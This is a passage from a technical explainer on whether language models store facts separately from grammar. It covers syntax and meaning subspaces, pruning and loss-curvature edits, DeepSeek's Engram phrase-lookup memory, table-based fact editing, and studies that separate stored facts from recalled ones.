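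For example, if $X$ is $(3,4)$ and $S$ is $(1,0)$, this leaves $(0,4)$. They then ran two tests. A probe had to identify which of the 96 patterns the sentence followed, and a search had to place the sentence's English paraphrase among the three closest matches. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3, as the share correct in the best layer:

| What they removed | Pattern identified | Paraphrase found |
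|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Syntax centroid | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Meaning centroid | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Syntax centroid of another pattern | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Meaning centroid of another sentence | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Removing the syntax centroid left the probe almost unable to identify the structure, but made paraphrases slightly easier to find. This makes sense because the paraphrases had different structures from the originals, so structural information made them harder to match. Removing the meaning centroid had a weaker, opposite effect. Two smaller models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, showed the same pattern.

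The separation was less complete by another of their measures, which is whether sentences that are close neighbours in the model's activations have paraphrases that are also close neighbours. Removing the syntax centroid weakened this match in meaning, especially in the middle layers, and some of the damage may not appear in the table because its figures come from the best layer for each test. Removing meaning left the match in structure almost unchanged. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that meaning depends partly on structure, since one has to know which noun goes with which verb. They did not subtract anything while a model was writing, so we don't know whether doing so would make its grammar fail.

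Representing a sentence's meaning is different from knowing a fact. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false, but its meaning is clear and it translates easily into Turkish. A model could represent that meaning perfectly without storing the real capital's name. These experiments separate a sentence's meaning from its structure, and neither tests whether the sentence is true.

Separate directions in activations don't have to come from separate parameters. Suppose a model has two activations, $a$ and $b$, whose sum carries the structure of a sentence and whose difference carries its meaning. An experimenter can set the sum to zero and leave the difference unchanged. But any parameter that affects only $a$ changes both the sum and the difference, so deleting it would alter both structure and meaning.

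## What is lost when weights are deleted

A more direct way to test whether facts and grammar are stored separately is to delete some of a model's parameters and see which abilities get worse. If the model's trivia score falls while its grammar stays intact, the lost facts depended on parameters that are not necessary for its grammar.

But grammar could also survive because the model stores common patterns many times over and rare ones only once. Suppose ten components can each handle verb agreement on their own, while a certain fact depends on a single component. If an experimenter deletes 30 percent of the components at random, the fact has a 30 percent chance of disappearing. Agreement disappears only if all ten of its components are deleted, which has a chance of about $0.3^{10}$, or six in a million. Grammar that survives damage may therefore take up more of the model than a fact that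 is lost, and its components may store facts as well.

Rarity seems to affect which facts a damaged model loses. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) compares several kinds of damage, including pruning (setting parameters to zero) and rounding, in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Models lost rare answers first and kept common knowledge, in much the same order whatever the damage. The paper likens this to semantic dementia. In Qwen models, the order varied more across random kinds of damage at 14 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion.

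### Pruning, trimming and dropping layers

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, pruned models of 13 to 33 billion parameters and measured how many parameters they could remove before a test score fell by more than a twentieth. The limit was 30 percent on TriviaQA questions asked without documents, and 50 percent when the prompt included a document with the answer. It was 70 percent on a test where the document gave a made-up answer that the model had to repeat. The models needed grammar to read the documents, so these results are indirect evidence that their grammar survived.

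They also pruned MLP layers and attention separately in a 13-billion-parameter model. Removing 60 percent of the MLP parameters hurt trivia performance more than removing the same share of the attention parameters. This fits the idea that MLP layers store facts, but the MLP layers also lost more parameters because they make up more of each block.

Deleting parameters can also improve factual answers. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, split a parameter matrix into pieces ranked by size,

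$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{\top}\qquad\text{with}\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$$

and removed those with the smallest $\sigma_i$. Doing this to one MLP matrix in a late layer of GPT-J raised its accuracy on a set of facts from 13.1 to 24.0 percent, with the largest gains on facts that were rare in its training text. On their own, the removed pieces favoured common words such as "the" and "of", or wrong answers of the right kind. Sharma and colleagues had searched for the layer and amount of trimming that helped most, so typical deletions needn't have this effect. Still, the result is a warning that a model's factual score can change without any change in which facts it has stored.

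Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole transformer blocks. Removing a block that adds little to the running total should do little harm, so they looked for consecutive blocks that left the total nearly unchanged, removed them and trained the model briefly to repair the damage. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 could lose up to roughly half its blocks before its score collapsed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem solving. But its predictions of ordinary text got steadily worse as they removed more blocks, and its score on school maths problems fell from the start.

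Gromov and colleagues suggest that the early layers store most knowledge and the later ones matter more for reasoning. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) also concludes that current models make poor use of the second half of their layers. But MMLU offers four answers to choose from, so a damaged model might recognise an answer it could no longer produce.

### Directions that many texts share

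*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a more selective deletion, intended to remove whatever a model uses to recite its training text word for word.

Their method relies on the curvature of the loss. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Changing the parameters slightly in some combination, or direction, may raise the loss sharply or hardly at all. Directions where the loss rises sharply have high curvature, and those where it barely rises are flat.

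The loss on a single memorized passage curves sharply along some directions in weight space, because a small change to the weights ruins the recitation. But different passages depend on different directions. If a change raises the loss on one memorized passage by 100 units and leaves 999 other texts unaffected, the average loss rises by only 0.1. A change to something that every text uses, such as grammatical agreement, might raise the loss on each text by only 1 unit, but the average would also rise by 1. Averaged over many texts, the directions used for memorized passages therefore look flat compared with the shared ones.

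To estimate the curvature for one parameter matrix $W$, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through the model. At each token they recorded the list of activations going into the matrix, $a$, and a list $g$ of how strongly the loss depends on each of the matrix's outputs. They then averaged the products:

$$A=\text{average of }aa^{\top},\qquad G=\text{average of }gg^{\top}$$

The eigenvectors of $A$, written $v_j$, are directions in the input, and each has an eigenvalue $\mu_j$ that is large if typical inputs are strong in that direction. The eigenvectors of $G$, written $u_i$, are directions in the output, with an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ that is large if the loss depends heavily on them. Any matrix of the right shape can be written as a sum of pieces that each connect one input direction to one output direction:

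$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^{\top},\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^{\top}Wv_j$$

The estimated curvature of a piece is $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The edit keeps pieces in descending order of curvature until they account for 60 percent of the total curvature, and deletes the rest. For example, if the values of $\lambda$ are 4 and 1 and the values of $\mu$ are 3 and 1, the four pieces have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first makes up 60 percent of the total of 20, so the edit deletes the other three.

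They applied this to the MLP layers in blocks 23, 24 and 25 of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, which has 32 blocks. In each layer they edited the two matrices that multiply the layer's input. They chose these settings by searching for edits that suppressed memorized text and did little other harm, so it is less surprising that the model stayed fluent. Each deleted piece is spread over a whole matrix, so the edit changes parameters throughout the matrix. If memorized text has a separate place in this model, that place is a set of directions that share their parameters with everything else in the matrix.

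### What the edited model lost

To test recitation, Merullo and colleagues used passages that the model had memorized. They gave it 64 tokens from a passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. For famous quotations, it had to supply the last eight tokens. The table gives these results with some of their other tests, in percent:

| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
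| Memorized training text | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Memorized quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66 |
| Facts without documents (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74 |
| TriviaQA without documents | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83 |
| TriviaQA with documents | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 86.3 | 85.4 | 99 |
| Spotting invalid arguments | 54.0 | 52.0 | 96 |
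| Evaluating expressions such as "not True and False" | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106 |

The two versions of TriviaQA are the best comparison because the model started with nearly the same score on both. It lost 13 points when it had to recall the answer and 4 points when it could read it. Unequal difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

The edited model's writing also looks fluent. Given "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley, of number four," from the first *Harry Potter* book, the original model continued correctly with "Privet Drive, were proud to say". The edited model inserted "London" after "Privet Drive". Another text began by describing the northern and part of the western borders of a township in Michigan. The original model continued that they form the boundary between two counties. The edited model wrote that they form "the southern border of the township", which is grammatical but geographically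 impossible.

Multiple-choice questions showed less damage, as they had when Gromov and colleagues removed layers. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the edited model's history score fell only from 34.7 to 33.1. A multiple-choice knowledge test may therefore miss much of the damage to a model's recall.

#### Fluency and perplexity

Perplexity is the study's closest measure of overall fluency. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is on average. It rose from 19.0 to 22.8, or by about a quarter of a bit per token. The rise is modest, but perplexity combines grammar, facts, topic and style in one number. If one token in a hundred depends on a rare fact, and a model that has forgotten these facts needs 5 extra bits for each such token, the average rises by only 0.05 bits and perplexity by less than 4 percent. The loss of an equally rare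 grammatical construction would be just as hard to detect.

Other results confirm that perplexity is a poor measure of lost facts. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) describes the LLM-KICK benchmark, on which models did much worse on knowledge tasks after pruning removed only 25 to 30 percent of their parameters, even though their perplexity barely rose. Models pruned with one family of methods lost over 97 percent of their accuracy on a set of factual questions, while their perplexity stayed reasonable.

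Merullo and colleagues also tried an earlier method, Balanced Subnet, which learns to switch off parameters so that a model fails on a given list of memorized passages but still predicts other text. It raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit, to 23.6, yet the TriviaQA score fell only from 78.0 to 76.6. The model became less fluent instead, completing "The opposite of up is" with "down" and then repeating the word "measure". So damage of that size does not always cause the loss of facts seen with the curvature edit, and the directions that edit removed seem to have mattered for recall in particular.

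#### Common facts and rare ones

The curvature edit affected some kinds of fact much more than others. Accuracy on questions about a country's largest city or a band's lead singer changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78 percent. Merullo and colleagues ranked these kinds of fact by an indirect measure of frequency from an earlier OLMo model with different training text, so the ranking is approximate. Still, the pattern is what one would expect, because the edit keeps whatever many texts use. Common facts and common grammar should both survive it, and a rare grammatical construction could be as vulnerable as the name of a chief executive.

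### Why arithmetic suffered too

Arithmetic fell further than factual recall after the edit. If the edit had separated facts from general ability, arithmetic should have survived, since one can calculate $47+38$ without having seen the answer. The model's score dropped from 29.2 to 11.6 percent on a test of multi-step arithmetic, and from 62.4 to 39.6 percent on counting objects. It kept about two thirds of its score in the maths part of MMLU-Pro, while its computer science score didn't fall.

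One GSM8K problem asks for the total number of sheep in three cities. The edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word and found that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260. Its grammar, method and multiplication were still intact.

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. A model of this size may have memorized many sums, in which case it recalls them as it recalls facts. Or it may calculate with precise machinery that is needed for few other texts, which would look just as flat when averaged across texts. Activations for arithmetic problems, like those for memorized passages, were relatively strong in the flat directions, which fits both explanations. The researchers say they can only speculate about why some tasks are more sensitive than others.

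The edit therefore doesn't cleanly separate language from facts. Logic and reading survived along with fluency, while some skill at calculation was lost along with recitations and rarer facts. The edit seems to separate what many texts share from what few texts use. Goodfire's *understanding memorization via loss curvature*, a post about the research, quotes a call to strip out some of a model's knowledge and keep its "cognitive core". A core produced by this method would be poor at arithmetic. The method also can't remove a chosen fact, and *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) notes that edits of this type do not allow the fine-grained deletion that unlearning requires.

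### Testing grammar before and after

Neither Merullo and colleagues nor the three earlier studies used BLiMP or a similar test of grammar. The closest task is hyperbaton, in which the model chooses the sentence with its adjectives in the normal order ("big red car" rather than "red big car"). The edited model's score fell from 77.2 to 72.8. Guessing earns 50, so with the correction used earlier for BLiMP, the score fell from 54.4 to 45.6, a loss of 16 percent, almost the same as the 17 percent loss on TriviaQA. The drop is only 11 questions out of 250 and could be chance, but it doesn't show that grammar was spared.

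Merullo and colleagues also warn that removing a matrix's smallest pieces, as Sharma and colleagues did, can make a model drop function words without changing its benchmark scores. They saw two examples of unusual text after trying that kind of edit and none after the curvature edit.

One compression study measured both grammar and factual recall. *Beyond Variance* (2026) compares a method that keeps the directions in which activations vary most with one that keeps the directions that most affect the loss. The first scored 82.3 on BLiMP and 41.2 on mLAMA, a multilingual version of LAMA. The second scored 83.1 and 48.7, so the choice of directions mattered far more for facts. Both BLiMP scores are about as high as the best of the 23 ordinary models in the comparison across sizes, so neither method can have done much harm to the grammar BLiMP covers. These results are better evidence for separation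 than a small rise in perplexity, but the facts were again probably rarer than the grammar, and an average over BLiMP can hide the loss of a rare rule.

*Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) removed attention heads and measured the effect on each type of BLiMP sentence pair separately, but it tested only grammar.

A proper test would measure grammar and factual knowledge in the same format. Grammar items would be BLiMP pairs, scored separately for each of the 67 types. Fact items would be pairs of true and false sentences, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the same sentence with "Sydney". Guessing would then score 50 percent on both, and the experimenter could choose items on which the intact model does equally well. The two sentences in a pair should have the same number of tokens. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic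 Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) adopted this restriction because differences in length skew the probabilities. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) recommends that pairs also match in word frequency, and criticises BLiMP's sentences for having too little structural variety.

The items would also have to include rare grammar and common facts, because the two explanations make different predictions only there:

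| Items | If facts are separate from grammar | If rare things are more fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Common grammar ("the dogs are") | Survives | Survives |
| Rare grammar ("It's herself who Karen criticized") | Survives | Falls |
| Common facts (the capital of France) | Falls | Survives |
| Rare facts (the founding date of a small museum) | Falls | Falls |

Random deletions of the same size would show how much of any difference comes from fragility alone. Finding a second deletion that damages grammar and spares facts would also help, since a difference in fragility could not explain both results. OLMo-2 would be a good model for the experiment because its training text is public, so researchers could count how often each fact and construction appears in it.

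## Engram: a model built with a separate memory

Deleting parts of an ordinary model doesn't show whether facts and grammar have separate parameters or whether rare things are just easier to destroy. Another approach is to give a model a separate memory, train it, and see what ends up there. In January 2026, researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and at Peking University introduced such a memory, called Engram. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a large table of short phrases inside a transformer.

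Cheng and colleagues wanted to build a better model, not to test how models store facts. Much of any text consists of names and set phrases, and an ordinary transformer needs several layers to identify what each one refers to. They cite earlier research in which a model read "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first few layers, the activations at "Wales" represented a country. They represented a royal title by the fourth layer, and Diana herself only in the sixth. Looking up the phrase directly in a table could free those layers for other work.

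Some earlier designs, such as REALM and RETRO, keep knowledge in an external store that engineers can update without retraining the model. The entries in an Engram table are parameters of the model itself, and training adjusts them along with the rest.

### Looking up a phrase

At each position, Engram looks up the last two tokens and the last three. Suppose the text so far ends in "Princess of Wales", with each word as one token. The lookup has four steps:

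1. Engram merges tokens that differ only in trivial ways, such as "Apple" and "apple". This reduces a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23 percent.
2. It takes "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales" as the phrases to look up.
3. It converts each phrase into row numbers with hash functions, which are fixed calculations that scatter phrases across the rows of a table. There are eight for each length of phrase, each with its own table, so the lookup finds 16 rows.
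4. It joins these rows into one list of numbers, $e_t$.

Hashing is necessary because 100,000 tokens can form 10 billion different pairs and far more triples, too many for each to have its own row. Some phrases therefore have to share a row, but using several tables of different sizes helps because phrases that share a row in one table can have separate rows in another. As a simplified example, suppose a hash function divides a phrase's number by the number of rows and takes the remainder. Phrases 23 and 30 would share row 2 in a table with 7 rows, but they would go to rows 3 and 0 in a table with 5 rows.

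The row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the rows before the model uses them. Cheng and colleagues kept a 100-billion-parameter table in a computer's ordinary memory instead of on its graphics processor, and the model ran at most 2.8 percent slower.

### How the gate works

The table returns the same rows for "of Wales" whether the text is about a princess or a rugby team. Engram therefore uses a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the result reaches the rest of the model:

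$$\alpha_t=\sigma\left(\frac{\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_t)^{\top}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(k_t)}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

- $h_t$ is the model's current list of activations at position $t$. It already reflects earlier words, because attention has run at least once.
- $k_t=W_Ke_t$ is a key that the parameter matrix $W_K$ computes from the retrieved rows.
- $\mathrm{RMSNorm}$ rescales a list so that its numbers have a typical size of 1.
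- $d$ is the length of the two lists.
- $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

With lists of four numbers, a perfect match gives $4/\sqrt4=2$ inside the brackets and a gate of 0.88. Exactly opposite lists give a gate of 0.12, and unrelated ones give 0.5. The study's main models use lists of 2,560 numbers, so their gates can come much closer to 0 or 1. An unrelated key leaves the gate half open, so to close it the model has to learn keys that point away from contexts where a phrase is unhelpful.

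A second matrix turns the rows into a value, $v_t=W_Ve_t$. Engram multiplies this by the gate, mixes in a little from nearby positions, and adds the result to the running total. Keys and values play similar roles in the account of MLP layers as memories, but in Engram the text alone determines which rows the model reads. Cheng and colleagues put Engram in blocks 2 and 15 of a 30-block model.

They found high gates at the ends of names such as "Alexander the Great" and of phrases such as "By the way". The model computes eight gates for each token, and they showed the ones that best fitted this pattern, so the examples may not be typical. The table can store anything that depends on the last two or three tokens, which includes stock phrases like "By the way" and some grammar as well as facts.

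### Switching the table off

After training the model, Cheng and colleagues suppressed the table's output and left the rest unchanged. The model kept 29 to 44 percent of its original scores on factual benchmarks, with TriviaQA the lowest at 29 percent, and 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension. They concluded that the table was the main store of the model's factual knowledge and that reading comprehension relied mostly on attention.

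They also warned that the model had never trained without the table, so switching it off could disrupt other abilities in unpredictable ways. They therefore concentrated on facts and reading, the two kinds of test with the most extreme results. Guessing may also widen the gap, since it earns points on multiple-choice reading tests but almost none on TriviaQA.

Cheng and colleagues report no test of grammar, so the reading scores have to serve as an indirect measure of language ability. A model that had lost most of its grammar could hardly keep 93 percent of its score on a reading test, but a model that kept that much might still write "the dogs is". The table could easily contribute to some kinds of agreement, for example by making plural nouns more likely after "those". But when the model has to choose between "is" and "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", "keys" is no longer among the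 last three tokens. Switching the table off might therefore damage agreement between neighbouring words but not agreement at a distance. Running BLiMP with the table off would test this.

The fall in factual scores also has two possible explanations. The table may store the facts, or it may identify the subject so that later layers can retrieve the facts. Some evidence supports the second. Cheng and colleagues compared activations at the ends of names and found that layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled about layer 12 of a similar model without a table. Engram seems to help the model recognise names sooner. Without the table, the model might not recognise Diana, and so might not recall facts about her that its later layers still held.

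### The same size with and without a table

A comparison between two models of 26.7 billion parameters puts the result in perspective. The ordinary model has its MLP layers split into experts, like some of the models in the capacity experiments. To make the Engram model, Cheng and colleagues removed 17 of the 72 selectable experts in each layer and put the freed 5.7 billion parameters into the table. Both models trained on the same 262 billion tokens and used 3.8 billion parameters per token. These are some of their scores, in percent:

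| Test | Without table | With table |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts about less popular subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| DROP (reading, often with arithmetic) | 55.7 | 59.0 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 58.4 | 60.6 |

The gain on MMLU is 3.0 points here. The paper's abstract gives 3.4, which is the gain on a revised version of the test. The two tests of plain recall improved least, and a model of the same size without a table recalled nearly as many facts using its ordinary parameters. Yet switching off the Engram model's table removed most of the facts it could recall. Training evidently made the model depend on the table for facts because the table was available.

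With its table off, the Engram model would score about 15 percent on TriviaQA, 29 percent of its usual score, with some 21 billion parameters still in use. An ordinary model with 4.1 billion parameters, trained on the same text, scored 33.0. The 21 billion parameters therefore had plenty of room for more facts, and the low score doesn't show how many they could have held if they had trained alone.

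Szymon Kocur (2026), in *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, found the same pattern with Chorus, a related design. He trained models on Polish text printed before 1918 and tested them on 688 questions. An ordinary model with 349 million parameters answered 23.3 percent correctly. A version with tables, which had roughly twice as many parameters, scored 24.0 percent, but only 6.7 percent when he set its phrase tables to zero after training. At 107 million parameters, the tables seemed to help more, raising the score from 16.1 to 21.1 percent. Kocur is cautious about this gain because two training runs of the ordinary model also differed significantly, and Chorus scored 16.9 and 18.5 percent at other training settings that gave similar predictions.

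#### How much of a model a table can replace

If larger models mostly used their extra parameters to store facts, a table might replace many of those parameters. Cheng and colleagues tested this by keeping a model's total size fixed and dividing its spare capacity between experts and a table. In a model with 9.9 billion parameters, the loss on unseen text fell from 1.7248 with no table to 1.7109 with about a fifth of the spare capacity in the table. The loss rose again when the table took much more than a quarter.

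Kocur's tables were also poor substitutes for ordinary parameters. When the added tables were about as large as the original model, each table parameter improved predictions as much as 0.14 to 0.31 ordinary parameters. A 47-million-parameter model with tables that brought its total to 1.07 billion parameters predicted text less well than an ordinary model with 107 million.

These results count against the idea that a large model's extra parameters work mainly as a list of phrases and their associations. They are weaker evidence against the growth claim, because a table indexed by two or three tokens can't easily hold a fact that appears in many wordings. An MLP layer can retrieve the same fact from any wording that produces similar activations, so the best share for a table doesn't estimate the share of parameters that hold facts.

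A larger table didn't add many facts either. When Cheng and colleagues enlarged theirs from 5.7 to 18.5 billion parameters, the model's score rose from 50.7 to 51.8 on TriviaQA and from 19.4 to 21.2 on PopQA. They suspect that the model needed more training to make full use of the larger table.

### Rare names in larger models

DeepSeek has since used Engram in a much larger model. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model has 196 billion parameters in Engram tables and 552 billion elsewhere, and it trained on 45 trillion tokens. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, set every row of its tables to zero. They did the same to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has a similar memory. The table shows the scores before and after, in percent, with the share kept in brackets:

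| Test | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 52.4 to 15.6 (30) | 39.6 to 26.7 (67) |
| NQ-open (questions people typed into a search engine) | 32.7 to 23.4 (71) | 32.9 to 27.8 (84) |
| TriviaQA | 82.8 to 68.4 (83) | 75.4 to 65.7 (87) |
| CMMLU (Chinese multiple-choice knowledge test) | 89.5 to 81.4 (91) | 88.8 to 84.3 (95) |

The DeepSeek model kept 83 percent of its TriviaQA score, whereas the first Engram model had kept only 29 percent. The newer model trained on about 170 times as much text, which may have been enough for its other parameters to learn common trivia as well. It lost much more on PopQA, whose subjects appear only occasionally even in a large collection of text. As with deletions in ordinary models, the loss depended partly on how rare the facts were.

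Chen and colleagues then looked at when the gates opened. In the PopQA question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", the gate they display was 0.035 at "The" in the title and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". In a sample of 115 million tokens, they counted about half a million uses of the rows looked up at "The", but at most 15 uses of the rows looked up at the other three tokens. Common phrases consist largely of function words, which carry most of the grammar, so the table seems to contribute more to rare names than to function words.

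This is some evidence that the table specialises in facts, though the model still partly relies on it to process common phrases. The correlation between rarity and high gates also ranged from almost zero (−0.02) to −0.63, depending on the layer, phrase length and kind of text. Chen and colleagues say that when the tables were set to zero, the answers stayed "well formed" but were factually wrong. But most answers to such questions are a name or a date, which leaves little room for a grammatical mistake.

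Models don't always store facts in a separate memory. *Think Twice* (2026), a report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes two models with a similar table that learned to keep their gates almost shut. After further training, the average gate value was no higher than 0.0141, and removing the table did almost no harm. The report says this may be because the models' first two blocks already combined neighbouring tokens before the table was used, or because too many phrases shared each row, which made the rows noisy. Both explanations suggest that a model learns to use a separate memory only when it is more useful than the parameters around it.

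### Changing facts in the table

If a model depends on a table for facts, engineers might be able to correct it by changing the table alone. The difficulty is that the table has entries for phrases, not facts. Two wordings of a question can lead to different entries, and one entry can serve many unrelated facts. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, deal with both problems. Suppose Alex has moved from Lab M to Lab N:

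1. The model writes several other ways of asking where Alex works.
2. The method searches for one change to the memory's output at Alex's name that makes the model answer "Lab N" for all the wordings.
3. It lists which phrases each wording looks up, then finds changes to their entries that add up to the change it needs.

The third step balances accuracy against side effects by minimising

$$\|AU-B\|^2+\sum_j\lambda_j\|u_j\|^2$$

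Each row of $A$ uses ones and zeros to show which phrases a wording contains. $u_j$ is the change to phrase $j$'s entry, and $U$ collects these changes. $B$ holds the changes needed in the memory's output. The penalty $\lambda_j$ is larger for short or common phrases, which unrelated text is more likely to use. If a wording contains two phrases that no other wording shares, and the first has nine times the penalty of the second, the first phrase's entry changes by a ninth as much as the second's.

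Cai and colleagues tested the method on LongCat-Flash-Lite, which also has a memory for phrases. They treated each phrase as having an entry of its own, which sets aside the problem of shared rows. After 2,000 edits to false facts, they obtained these scores, in percent:

| Method | Edit succeeds | Same, in other wordings | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| Changing experts (MoEEdit) | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
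| Training only the entries at the subject's name | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96 percent of its average score on six tests of general ability. The largest drop was on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, perhaps because the two wordings can use different entries and only some had been edited. Whether an edit works still depends partly on the phrases in the question. About 2 percent of the new wordings used none of the entries edited for the relevant fact, and these accounted for half of the failures on new wordings.

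The results show that engineers can change many facts through the memory alone without much damage elsewhere. They don't show that the memory held the original facts, just as a successful edit to an MLP layer doesn't show that the layer held the original fact. When Cai and colleagues disabled the updates for an edited fact, the model went back to favouring the old answer. That answer must still have been available from the original parameters, but these include both the memory and the rest of the model, so the result doesn't show which part stored the fact.

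### Stored content and the route to it

Yanan Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, separated a memory's contents from the way the model accesses them. Niu trained small models on about 40,000 invented facts, each stating a relation between two made-up things. The main design runs the same three layers four times and reads from a memory between runs. The memory consists of 128 experts, and a small learned matrix called a router selects which ones to use. Unlike Engram, which selects entries directly from the text, the router bases its selection on the model's activations.

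Averaged over five trained models, the share of facts recalled was:

| Condition | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| Intact | 99.8% |
| Memory's output switched off | 33% |
| Contents of the experts set to zero | 2.0% |
| Router set to zero | 1.3% |
| Model trained without a memory | 99.8% |

The router has only 98,304 parameters, about 0.15 percent as many as the memory. Setting them to zero left the experts intact, but the model could then recall almost none of the facts. A large drop in recall after deleting parameters therefore doesn't show that those parameters held the facts. This supports the possibility that Engram's table works partly by helping the model recognise a subject whose details are stored elsewhere.

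The second and third conditions both remove what the memory contributes, yet one left 33 percent of the facts and the other 2 percent. Niu cautions against treating them as the same test, since the second condition removes the memory's final output and the third alters the experts inside it. The exact share of facts that survives an ablation can evidently depend heavily on how the experimenter performs it, which is a reason not to read too much into Engram's 29 percent.

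Niu also deleted random parts of the experts. With a quarter of their parameters gone, the models still recalled 99.7 percent of the facts, but their accuracy on new questions that combined two facts fell from 81 to 52 percent. With half gone, recall was still 79 percent, but accuracy on the combined questions was 2 percent. Damage to a store of facts can harm reasoning before it has much effect on simple recall.

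The model trained without a memory recalled the invented facts just as well, as expected from the comparison between models of equal size. The models differed when Niu edited a fact and asked questions that combined it with another. In models with a memory, 71 to 96 percent of the answers changed to match the edit. In ordinary transformers, at most 3 percent did, even though the answer to a direct question about the edited fact changed every time. In models that reused their layers but had no memory, 4 to 30 percent did.

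Niu had to edit different kinds of parameter in the two groups, and another editing method might work better in ordinary transformers. Still, a model with a memory seems to use the same entry whether it is stating a fact or using that fact as a step towards another answer. Niu's results contain no evidence that ordinary transformers do this, so the ease of editing a purpose-built memory is a poor guide to how other models store facts.

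## Facts that are stored but not recalled

A language model that can't say which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester, may have stored the answer (Oasis) but failed to retrieve it. People usually conclude that the model doesn't know the answer, and a trivia score falls by the same amount whether the fact is missing or just not retrieved. Under the growth claim, the higher scores of larger models are a sign that they hold more facts, so it matters how much of the gain comes from better retrieval.

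The word "stored" can mean three things. In the weakest sense, a model has stored a fact if any method, however artificial, can recover it. In a stronger sense, the model also uses the fact to answer ordinary questions. In the strongest sense, the model holds the fact in one place, so deleting a particular set of parameters would remove the fact from all its answers. People who say that a model keeps a fact in a few neurons usually mean the strongest sense, but much of the evidence concerns the weaker ones.

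### Completing a passage and answering questions

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested storage and retrieval separately, using 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One article explains that three former members of the band Friends Again formed a new band, Love and Money, with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Each model took two kinds of test on this fact:

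- In the encoding test, the model reads the article up to the word "bassist" and has to continue. In a second version, a question asking for the bassist's name replaces the unfinished sentence. The model has encoded the fact if it passes either version.
- In the knowledge test, the model has no passage to read. Two questions, worded differently, ask who the bassist was. Two more ask in reverse which band Paterson formed with the three musicians. The model knows the fact only if it passes all four.

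Each model answered every question eight times. It passed if more than half of its answers were right, ignoring any that were vague or only partly right. In the knowledge test, it answered both with thinking (writing out intermediate steps before the answer) and without it. Calderon and colleagues did not allow thinking in the encoding test, because it might let a model work out an answer it hadn't stored.

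They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI. The table shows six, including all four sizes of Gemma 3, an open family from Google. The figures are percentages of all facts, except in the last column, which gives direct recall as a percentage of the encoded facts:

| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled | Direct recall of encoded facts |
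|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 6 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 24 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 37 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 47 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 65 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 74 |

The smallest Gemma had not encoded 87 percent of the facts it could not recall even with thinking. The figure was 42 percent for the largest Gemma and 13 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Most errors in the strongest models therefore concern facts that the model can supply when it sees the original passage.

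### More facts stored, and more of them retrieved

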